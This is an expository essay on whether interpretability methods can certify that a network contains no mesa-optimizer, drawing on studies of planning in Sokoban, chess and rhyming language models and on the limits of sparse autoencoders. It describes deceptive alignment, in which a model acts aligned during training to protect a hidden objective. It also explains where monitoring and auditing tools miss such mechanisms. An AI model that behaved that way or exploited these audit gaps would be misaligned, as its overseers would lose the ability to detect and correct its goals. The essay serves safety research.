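# Certifying the Absence of an Inner Optimizer Through Enumerative Interpretability

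## What it means to certify that a network contains no inner optimizer

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numerical parameters. Developers choose an architecture and a score, and a training algorithm, nearly always some form of gradient descent, adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs score well. An inner optimizer is a trained network, or part of one, that searches over possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. Such a network can do well in training while pursuing an objective the developers never intended. Its good behavior may then be poor evidence that its objective is the intended one. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes, a model with its own objective that also understands it is in training can behave as if aligned so that training does not change the objective.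 Interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, offers a more direct check. Whether it could ever support the claim that a given network contains no inner optimizer depends first on what that claim means.

### The definition, and a maze

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the concept of an inner optimizer, which it calls a "mesa-optimizer". It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through a space of options (outputs, plans, strategies) and ranks them by an objective explicitly represented inside the system. The definition depends on a system's internal process, not its behavior. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because the search was done by its designer and the cap itself runs none.

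Suppose a developer trains a network to output a path through one long maze. The network might store the list of turns. Or it might store a map of the maze, extend several partial paths, drop the ones that hit dead ends and output the one that reaches the exit. Both networks would output the same path on the training maze. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the stored list grows with the maze while a general path-finding procedure stays short, so a training process that favors short programs could produce the search procedure even if it only sees one maze.

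A new maze would expose the network that recalls turns, but not every network that solves mazes without searching. A network that follows the right-hand wall never compares two paths, yet it gets through any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary.

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why training might produce a network that searches. An environment has N different instances, each of which needs its own policy. Training can apply P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the space of remaining policies. It uses f(x) of those bits to produce a network that can itself do x bits of search, and the rest to tune heuristics for the N instances. Each instance then receives (P − f(x))/N + x bits in total. As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not, so diverse environments favor search inside the network. They call this a toy model with questionable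 assumptions, and they note that a penalty on running time instead favors heuristics that training has worked out in advance.

### Where the definition blurs

Certifying that a network contains no inner optimizer requires a definition of "optimizer" that settles every borderline mechanism before the checking starts. A vague definition matters less when a researcher finds a search, because a network that expands a game tree and scores the leaves is an optimizer on almost any definition. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition exists, and Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define".

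Partial planning is the most common source of trouble. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives the example of a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who probably runs no real tree search and relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower searching. The essay predicts that trained networks will likewise be a messy stack of heuristics with pieces of search mixed in, and no separate module for an inspector to identify. It also shows that the 2019 wording can be read very broadly or very narrowly. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain attention layers that scan earlier positions in the text and reweigh them. This might technically count as search, in which case every transformer contains an optimizer. If only the clean, repeated application of one procedure counts, hardly any transformer does.

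The evidence on this point is mixed. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, reports that models do arithmetic using a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single step-by-step algorithm, which is consistent with the essay's view. But one reader of the essay objected that a network with enough layers might well learn the textbook algorithm for a small packing problem. The Go program AlphaGo Zero still plays very well with its tree search switched off. According to the essay, the network may be simulating moves, or its heuristics may be very good.

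The definition also deliberately excludes some powerful systems. Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes processes that try out and compare explicit options from processes that steer along a single path using feedback. Thermostats and guided missiles are in the second group, although a missile may carry a simple model of its target and compute its course from a formula. Thermostats, such missiles and the wall-following maze network are not optimizers in the 2019 sense. A perfect test could therefore find no inner search in a network that still strongly steers the world toward a particular outcome.

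Language models make a search harder to locate. A language model produces text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and each token takes one forward pass, a single run through all the layers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that a single pass struggles with a search whose number of steps depends on the input, because the number of layers is fixed. It adds that written intermediate steps remove this limit by letting the model record partial results and build on them. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 solved 96% of a set of maze images by turning each picture into a grid of text and then enumerating paths in writing, over thousands of tokens. An inspector who looked at any one pass might see only bookkeeping, because the search runs across many passes.

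The search also doesn't have to appear in the written text. The same 2026 survey describes models that solved complex reasoning tasks while generating only dots, apparently because each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a 3.5-billion-parameter model that iterates on its internal state without writing words. Early steps picked out plausible answers with little computation, and later steps sometimes overrode them. The study tested one model on 260 four-choice questions, so it shows that hidden iterated search is possible but provides little evidence of how common it is.

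Learning from the prompt also blurs the line. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) hypothesizes that training on next-token prediction installs a small optimizer in the forward pass, which fits a temporary model to the earlier tokens by reducing its prediction error and then uses that model to predict the next token. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves a version of this for a simple transformer. Under a certain condition on the data, the trained network carries out one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem. The paper also proves that the network does not perform plain gradient descent in general. One step of gradient descent probably counts as a search by the letter of the definition, since it moves through a space of candidate models toward a better score. But hardly anyone worries about a network that fits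 a line to its prompt, and a certificate that such a mechanism would void is not very useful.

### Four claims that go under one name

"This network contains no inner optimizer" can stand for several claims, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for another.

| Claim | A finding that would refute it | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| No search at all | Any comparison of options against an internal score, in one pass or over many | Harm from stored rules or from feedback control |
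| No search within one forward pass | A comparison of options before a single token comes out | A search spread over thousands of written steps |
| No search for an objective other than the intended one | A search that ranks options by some other score | A strong search for an intended objective that was a bad choice |
| No harmful behavior | One harmful output | A search for another objective that has done no damage |

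A network that does no search at all does no search within a pass and no search for the wrong objective, but it may still do harm. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say that their underlying worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

The claim about objectives matters most for safety and is also the most demanding, since an inspector has to find every search and then determine what each one is for. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with another maze. The developer rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that searches for routes to doors and an agent that searches for routes to red things earn identical rewards. They behave differently only when the doors are blue and there are other red objects in the maze, so no record of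 their behavior before then can distinguish them.

The claim that a network does no search at all is probably already false for any model that reasons at length in writing, given how GPT-5.5 handles mazes. The realistic targets for interpretability are therefore the claims about a single forward pass and about objectives.

### What researchers look at inside a network

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the numbers in earlier layers. A single entry in a layer's list is often called a neuron. Activations change with every input, unlike the network's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. In a transformer, units called attention heads also move information from one position in the text to another. Anyone with a copy of the network can record all of its activations exactly, so the difficulty is working out what they mean.

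A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as "there is a wall to the left" or "this path is a dead end". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations. If a layer has 1,000 neurons, its activations form a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the strength of a feature is how far that point lies along the feature's direction. The direction usually doesn't line up with a single neuron. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews many studies in which single neurons respond to several unrelated things.

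The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for at most 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these directions to represent extra features, though the features then interfere with one another somewhat. In *Interpretability*, a 2021 call for research proposals, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah explains how this makes a network harder to audit. An auditor can recognize bias if a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, but it is hard to know what to conclude if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron.

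A circuit is a group of features and the weights connecting them, which together carry out a step of the computation. In Olah's example, a wheel detector in an image classifier feeds a car detector. The weights connecting them should be positive only at the bottom of the image, because cars have their wheels at the bottom. A search circuit would presumably need parts that hold options, parts that score them, and connections that pass an option forward based on the scores.

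Ablation tests whether a component affects the network's output. The researcher replaces the component's activation with zero or its average value and runs the network again. If the maze network still finds the exit without its "dead end" feature, either the feature played no part or another part of the network compensated for its loss. In a more informative variant, the researcher copies in the component's activation from a different input and checks whether the output changes to suit that input.

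Training loss is the number that training reduces. For a language model, it is usually the average, over all tokens in the data, of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers also commonly use loss to test explanations, by ablating everything an explanation omits and measuring how much the loss rises. Because the loss is an average, ablating a mechanism that runs on one token in a million raises it by only 0.00001, even if the loss on that token rises by 10.

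### One example against every candidate

The claim that a network contains a search circuit is existential, so one good example proves it, no matter how the researcher found the example or how much of the network went unexamined. The claim that a network contains no search circuit is universal, because it covers every mechanism the network might contain. One search circuit refutes it, and finding mechanisms that aren't searches doesn't prove it while any others remain unexamined.

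*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how many of the 144 attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small carry the answer when the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. A set of heads counts as carrying the answer if swapping in their activations from another prompt makes the model prefer that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. Three heads are enough, and finding one such set proves it. Showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out all 144 single heads and all 10,296 pairs. Five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their random seed, needed just two heads and were about as accurate, so the difference could not be seen from task performance.

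The universal claim is especially hard to establish because heads are only one way to divide a network. A search could use single neurons, directions spread over many neurons, or several layers at once. The options it compares also need not be moves. *Searching for Searching for Search* observes that a process can search over outcomes and work backward, over intermediate points such as the chokepoints of a maze, or over whole groups of options. An inspector who looks only for lists of moves will miss these searches.

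There are two broad ways to establish a universal claim, and the first is to check every case. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports his intuition that people could understand a whole network if they put in the effort to inspect every neuron, and the later proposal called enumerative safety applies the same hope to features. Olah's 2021 text frames the idea as a proof by induction. Researchers would describe what every neuron does, then show, layer by layer, that if the description of one layer is correct, the weights produce what is described for the next. Olah hoped this kind of understanding would let researchers either rule out mesa-optimization or recognize it and raise concern. The second way is to give an argument that rules out all candidates at once. For example, Hubinger and colleagues note that a plain lookup table, which learns a separate output for each input, can never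 be a mesa-optimizer, so nobody needs to inspect its entries to rule one out.

An investigation that finds no search in the network is neither of these. It supports the negative claim only to the extent that it would have found a search if there were one.

### What a certificate has to state

He and colleagues define a certificate as a rule for deciding whether to assert a claim about a mechanism, where the probability of asserting the claim when it is false is at most α, whatever the true mechanism is. A certificate that a network contains no inner optimizer has to specify the property it rules out, the sets of mechanisms and inputs it covers, and the error level α.

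For the maze network, the certified claim might be that no set of up to two attention heads carries the chosen path on ten-by-ten mazes from a stated generator, with an error level of 5%. The swap that He and colleagues used could test whether a set of heads carries the path.

Each part of that sentence limits what the certificate establishes. The property is testable, but it doesn't distinguish search from recall, because a head can carry the chosen path whether the network found it by comparing alternatives or remembered it. The set of mechanisms excludes a search spread across ten heads or many forward passes. The inputs exclude larger mazes and, if the generator draws only red doors, mazes with blue ones. A wider scope would close each of these gaps but make the certificate harder to obtain. He and colleagues found universal claims far harder to establish than existential ones, even within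 sets of two heads.

An error level α of 5% limits how often the procedure certifies a network that contains the search mechanism, but it does not make a certified network 95% likely to be clean. Suppose 900 of 1,000 networks contain the mechanism and the procedure wrongly certifies 5% of them, which is 45. If it also certifies half of the 100 clean networks, it issues 95 certificates in total, and 45 of them are false.

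## Experiments on networks that were found to plan

An investigator who finds no inner optimizer needs reason to think the method would have found one if one existed. The most direct check is to try the method on a network that does plan. Researchers have studied three such networks closely: a small one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, a larger one that plays chess, and the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In all three cases, they had a fairly clear idea beforehand of what a plan would look like.

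### Plans in a Sokoban player

A Sokoban player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays this game, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). The version that later studies examine has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, each of which is a grid of activations with one entry for each square of the board.

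The DRC learned by trial and error. It received rewards for placing boxes and a small penalty for each step, but nobody gave it a model of the game or a planning procedure. It still rivaled systems with a built-in planner. Guez and colleagues also found that six extra steps of computation before the first move raised its success rate by 4.7%, according to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024). We would expect this from a network that plans, but extra computation could also help one that relies on complicated heuristics.

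Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself inside the network. They defined planning as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and choosing moves accordingly. They then guessed that the network might store a plan by representing two things for each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

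They tested the guess with linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a given property from a network's activations, and a linear probe does this by computing a weighted sum of the activations for each possible value of the property. The smallest probes used only the 32 activations that one layer holds for one square. With 160 weights, these probes had little capacity to compute the plan themselves, yet they predicted the network's future moves far better than probes given the raw board.

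Across a board, the decoded arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets over successive passes. In some levels, the network dropped a blocked route and formed a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting, the decoded plan matched its later actions more closely.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They used 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which one box had a short and a long route to its target. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction of travel to the activations where the long route began. The network then took the long route in 90% to 99% of the walking levels, depending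 on which layer they edited, and in 56% to 81% of the box levels. Edits of similar size from untrained probes succeeded in 28% to 34% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the box levels.

In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on harder levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Edits to the box plan changed the network's actions as intended 49% of the time on average. The figure rose to 83% when they excluded obvious dead ends and counted a success if the edit worked in any of the three alternative directions. The probe for the player's path also predicted fairly well, but edits based on it worked only 7% of the time. Editing a property can therefore have little effect on behavior even when the property is easy to decode.

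They also explained why the DRC sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. Training apparently taught the network to stall until its plan was ready. Its plan improves about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and giving it six extra steps of computation before its first move removes about 75% of the early circles.

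### How the network builds and compares routes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure that produces these plans. They inspected all 96 channels of the DRC by hand and found that 59 carry parts of the plan. For example, a high activation in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets switch on short pieces of route next to them.
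2. Other weights lengthen each piece by a few squares per pass, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They favor going straight over turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop a route from growing. The weights that lengthen routes also carry these negative values back along a blocked one and erase it, so that another can take over.
4. If a box has two possible routes, the channels for different directions suppress each other at that square until the stronger one wins.

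Several interventions support this account. Erasing what the 59 path channels had carried over from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing this to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels. In a level with two equally good routes, deleting the weights between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active at once. Making the weights that lengthen routes 1.4 times as strong let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Four more networks trained from different random seeds had the same kinds of weights.

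Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer. This seems right on a broad reading of the 2019 definition, since the network generates routes that compete with each other and acts on the winner. Its objective is harder to identify. The network tends to take short routes mainly because they connect first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. They regard the path activations as a learned value function, which does not account for the length of a route even though training penalized every step. Someone who thinks an optimizer must have an explicitly represented objective could accept all of these findings and still deny that the DRC is one.

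Planning is spread across the network rather than confined to a separate module. The path channels make up more than half of the network's channels, and Bush and colleagues could decode plans from every layer. The account is also incomplete, since 21 of the 96 channels have no label, even though the network has only 1.29 million parameters.

### A missed comparison of routes

The 2024 study had examined the same trained network and concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search. It defined search as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best one. The researchers looked for a number representing each plan's value. They could read the network's overall estimate of future reward from the whole board almost perfectly, but found no sign of separate values for competing plans. They also found little relationship between how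 much thinking time a level needed and how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine on it.

A year later, the study of path channels found competing routes in that network and the weights that determine which one is taken. The earlier tests had probably failed because they assumed a search that gives each plan a separate value and requires computation that grows like that of A*. The routes compete within the path activations, from which the 2024 probes were already decoding the plan. The 2024 study left open the possibility that the network might search with a different heuristic.

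The team got this null result despite having full access to a small network that they already believed was planning. An auditor of a large language model would start from a much weaker position.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without that program. The network has 109 million parameters in 15 layers, and it takes a board position and assigns a probability to each legal move in one forward pass. It is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so its activations are laid out like the board.

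Leela's final stage scores a move using only the activations for the square a piece leaves and the square it lands on, so the researchers guessed that earlier layers might store future moves on those squares too. To find positions where the network would need to look ahead, they took 900,000 puzzles and removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong. That left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

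In one of these puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. If Leela finds the sacrifice by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of move before any piece has moved there. The researchers tested this by replacing the activation for one square with the activation from a run on a slightly altered board.

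Across the puzzles, doing this in layer 10 to the landing square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88. Log odds are log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability, so this drop would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the one with the largest effect lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

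One attention head often carried information from the landing square of this later move back to the landing square of the first. Zeroing the single number that governs this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. This had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together.

The researchers also found 78 heads whose connections follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on the consequences of the later move in puzzles with longer solutions, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. A probe identified the later move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

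Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search, because they studied a single line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several. They also do not claim to know the exact algorithm. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends the work to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting both players' moves, though the probe for the seventh was much less accurate. Cruz also used 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play and reports that Leela considers more than one line. Disrupting the squares of one line often led it to choose the other.

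The evidence depends heavily on the type of position. In 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues kept, the opponent replies on the square where the player has just landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. This happens in only 47% of the puzzles they started with, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where it doesn't happen. Cruz found that the prominent head matters most when the opponent captures in this way and the player's next move lands on another square. When the opponent replied on a different square from the one where the player had just landed, no single head had a strong effect. An auditor who tested only those positions, one head at a time, could easily have reported that Leela does not look ahead.

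Watching Leela's moves could also mislead an auditor. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found the move Leela would choose at each layer by feeding the intermediate activations to its output stage. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which a middle layer gave the correct move but the final output was a different one. About 46% of the puzzles ended in checkmate, and in about half of those the mate was only two moves away. An auditor who saw Leela miss such a mate might conclude that it doesn't look ahead.

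But when Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles, they found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. The late layers had shifted the choice toward safer moves. Steering the activations against that preference recovered 71.7% of the correct moves. Jenner and colleagues had left out the puzzles that Leela failed because they saw no reason to expect it to represent the best line in them, but it often did.

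### Rhymes in language models

The best-known case in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey and colleagues investigated whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme in advance or chooses it at the end of the line. Features for candidate words such as "rabbit" and "habit" become active at the line break, six tokens before Haiku writes "rabbit", according to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). Lindsey and colleagues identified these features with a replacement model, an interpretable network that stands in for part of the original. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) pointed out that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt under study, whereas their own analysis of the DRC's weights applies to any input.

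*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* looked for the same kind of planning in a model that anyone can inspect, Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters. It found no evidence of planning on a rhyming poem. The paper's working hypothesis is that the model improvises, combining cues from sound and theme late in the line to pick the rhyme.

*What's the plan?* (2026), by contrast, reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using a dataset of 1,050 lines from ten rhyme families and 500 questions. It distinguishes forward planning, in which the model represents the target rhyme by the end of the first line, from backward planning, in which it chooses the words of the second line to lead up to the rhyme. It also found that steering the models' activations could change the rhyme they produced.

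Other studies found planning mainly in larger models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. Only the largest models in the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families showed a clear planning signal. For models with up to 8 billion parameters, the confidence intervals included zero. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) steered Qwen3 models toward a new rhyme and succeeded in those with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

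The 2026 study of scale also tested for backward planning. It gave each model the middle of a line written under steering toward a new rhyme, then let the model finish the line without steering. If the steered text had been leading up to the new rhyme, the model should have ended the line with it. Instead, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, although this figure is somewhat inflated because the test used only couplets the models had rhymed successfully. The study concludes that these models plan forward but not backward.

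*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) is the most careful of the null results. It applied every direction it found for steering the rhyme in small open models at the line break, over 8,640 generated lines, and the rhyme did not change. The same directions did change the rhyme when applied at the point where the model writes the rhyming word, so the edits worked. An earlier version concluded that these models improvise. The current version, revised after reviewers objected, says only that the Haiku result was "not recovered", rather than "refuted".

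Its other two possible explanations are that planning appears only above some size between 2.6 billion parameters and the much larger size of Haiku, or that the small models plan in a form that its feature-based tools cannot detect. The second could also help explain why *What's the plan?*, which used simpler techniques, reports planning in models as small as 1 billion parameters. The two studies might instead be measuring different things, since steering shows that a model can use a rhyme that someone puts into its activations, but not that the model would have put one there itself.

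### Known planners as positive controls

The Haiku result counts against the broadest claim a certificate could make about a language model, that it does no planning at all. If the positive results for open models hold up, the claim is false for some of those as well. It is less clear whether Haiku searches within a single forward pass. Features for two candidate endings are active before it writes the first word of the line, but this does not show that it ranks the endings by an objective.

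A certificate for such a model has to be narrower. It might cover only the absence of search for an objective other than the intended one, or the absence of a stated form of search on stated inputs. Certifying the claim about objectives takes more than detecting plans. Researchers could decode and edit the DRC's plans well before they established that its learned values ignore route length.

Narrower claims would still rest on null results, which need positive controls, meaning cases where the mechanism is known to be present. An analyst could fix a method in advance, run it on the DRC and see whether it detects competing routes. If it doesn't, its failure to find search in another network is very weak evidence that none is there. The two tests for search from 2024 would fail this check. In Leela, testing heads one at a time works for some types of position but not others, so the control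 must also resemble the inputs the certificate covers.

A method that passes has shown only that it can find planners that are fairly easy to study. In both the DRC and Leela, activations correspond to squares of a board. The chess puzzles come with the correct line of play, and it is easy to tell where a rhyme belongs. If a language model were planning toward an objective that nobody had thought of, researchers would have no such labels for training a probe. There may also be planners that current methods cannot detect, and these could not be included as controls.

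The methods that worked on the DRC do not transfer directly to language models, because text has no board. The natural control is another language model that plans. Haiku is the best-documented example, but outside researchers cannot inspect its activations. Small open models are a poor substitute as long as studies disagree about whether they plan.

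## Inventories of features and how much they leave out

Researchers found plans in the Sokoban and chess networks partly because they had a good guess about what a plan would look like. An auditor of a language model usually has no such guess. Enumerative safety is a proposal to work without one by listing every unit of the network's computation and checking that none takes part in a harmful mechanism. In principle, this would cover even mechanisms that nobody had thought to look for.

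### The proposal and its premises

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a complete list of features would provide a "universal quantifier" over the network's units, so an auditor could make claims that begin "for every feature". They call this a significant step toward saying that certain types of circuit don't exist. If each feature had its own neuron, the auditor could list the features by going through the neurons. Superposition rules this out. It also rules out finding one feature's direction, deleting it from the activations and looking for the next, because deleting one direction removes part of the others.

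A complete list of a model's features would make it easy to say that the model has no "deceptive behavior" feature, but "Toy Models of Superposition" says this is not quite the right claim. A model that represents the world will represent deception, because people deceive each other. The useful claim would be that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. Similarly, a language model that has read about chess engines probably has a feature for tree search, and finding that feature would not show that the model runs a tree search.

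Olah (2023) points out in *Interpretability Dreams* that machine learning normally measures average performance over some distribution of inputs, whereas a claim like "a model will never lie" covers every input, including ones unlike anything in training. He hopes that a complete set of features would give researchers "a hook to enumerate over", and so a way to address all of a model's behavior at once. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and thinks it would require solving both superposition and the problem of analyzing very large models.

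The proposal could certify that a network contains no inner optimizer only if four premises hold:

1. The list is complete, so no feature that matters is missing.
2. The labels are right, so a feature described as "words about gardening" does nothing else of importance.
3. The units are real, meaning that the network computes with these features and they aren't an artifact of how researchers divided up its activations.
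4. Facts about features combine into facts about algorithms, so that someone who knows every feature can tell whether the network searches.

### How researchers build the list

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features. For a list of activations x, it produces the approximation

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

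Each d is a direction in the dictionary, each f is how strongly that direction is active on this input, and b is a fixed offset. If every direction has length one, training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ). The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second pushes most of the f values to zero. The residual, x − x̂, is the part of the activations that the dictionary does not reproduce.

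The autoencoder learns its entries without labels, so nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for. But the objective only rewards accuracy and sparsity. It doesn't require that people can understand the entries or that the network uses them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe this objective as a proxy, and say it is unclear how to trade accuracy against sparsity or how they would know if they had chosen a good balance.

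### Coverage in a production model

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many entries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Entries in the dictionary | Dead entries | Live entries | Rarity at which a concept has even odds of its own feature |
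|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million | About once in 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | About once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | About once in 12 million tokens |

The last column applies a pattern that the researchers found for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each dictionary, a concept was more likely than not to have its own feature once its frequency in the text passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live entries.

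The researchers also searched the largest dictionary for features representing London boroughs. Sonnet can list every borough and name dozens of streets in many areas of the city, but they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. For each concept in tests like this one, they took the five most active features at the end of a prompt, had a model describe what each responds to, and had a person judge whether the description was specific to the concept. A feature could therefore exist but be missed because it ranked below the top five or was poorly described.

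A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But if a search can also be represented as an unremarkable combination of common features, an auditor who reads the entries one by one won't find it.

The researchers had no estimate of how many features Sonnet contains, but thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short, even for the one layer they studied. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with these methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. He put the number found in Sonnet at over 30 million, which seems to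 include the dead entries.

The missing features are probably mostly rare ones. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) points out that Claude can answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in San Francisco, but the dictionary has features only for some of the city's neighborhoods. Each neighborhood presumably has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times more features. In the same notes, Olah compares these rare features to dark matter. They could be the vast majority of features, and it may be impossible to find those below a certain frequency without a breakthrough.

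How much this matters for a certificate depends on how often the inner optimizer would run. A search that helps produce ordinary text would use common features, and a large dictionary probably contains many of them. If a search ran on only one token in a billion, the frequency pattern suggests that a dictionary would need about a billion live entries to include a feature for that search, roughly 85 times as many as the largest Sonnet dictionary had. This estimate is rough because the researchers established the pattern for concepts that a single word can name. They also trained the dictionaries on plain text, without the conversation-formatted data used to fine-tune Claude, so a mechanism specific to conversations could be rarer in that text than when the model is in use.

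### What remains after the dictionary grows

If the residual consisted only of features that the dictionary hadn't learned yet, larger dictionaries would steadily shrink it toward zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They took dictionaries that others had trained on three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and tried to predict each residual from the original activations with a linear formula.

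The formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the residual itself, depending on the dictionary. A similar formula for the size of the residual usually explained between 70% and 95%. It is not obvious why unrelated missing features would be this predictable.

Engels and colleagues then split the residual into the part that the linear formula predicts and the part that it doesn't. In the middle layers they studied most closely, larger dictionaries with the same number of active entries shrank the predicted part but left the unpredicted part roughly constant. New autoencoders trained on the unpredicted part reconstructed it less accurately and found less interpretable features than those trained on the predicted part, which suggests that the unpredicted part contains fewer unlearned features.

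When the researchers replaced the model's activations with reconstructions, each part of the residual contributed to the rise in loss in proportion to its size. The network therefore uses something in the unpredicted part, even though a longer list of features doesn't seem to capture it.

The claim that the unpredicted part would stay constant for much larger dictionaries is a projection from existing ones, so we should treat it with caution. Using the outputs of dictionaries from earlier parts of the model noticeably reduced the unpredicted part, while choosing the active entries more carefully helped only slightly. Better methods may reduce it further, but an auditor can't assume that adding entries to an ordinary dictionary will eventually complete the list.

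A second dictionary does not provide an independent check on the first. Engels and colleagues found that larger dictionaries perform poorly on mostly the same passages of text as smaller ones. Two dictionaries that each miss 10% of mechanisms would together miss only 1% if their failures were independent, but could miss close to 10% if they fail in the same places.

The percentage of variance explained is also a poor measure of whether the list includes the important parts. Like the training loss, it is an average, so leaving out a rarely active feature barely changes it. A small part can matter a great deal, as the single attention connection in Leela did. A dictionary could explain 99% of the variance and still leave out the part that compares options.

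### Labels that fit the text but not the computation

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. *Circuits Updates* distinguishes two ways to check the label. A feature's specificity is the probability that the concept is present when the feature is active, and its sensitivity is the probability that the feature is active when the concept is present. Specificity is easier to measure because it only takes a sample of passages that activate the feature. Measuring sensitivity requires a representative set of passages that contain the concept, whether or not they activate the feature.

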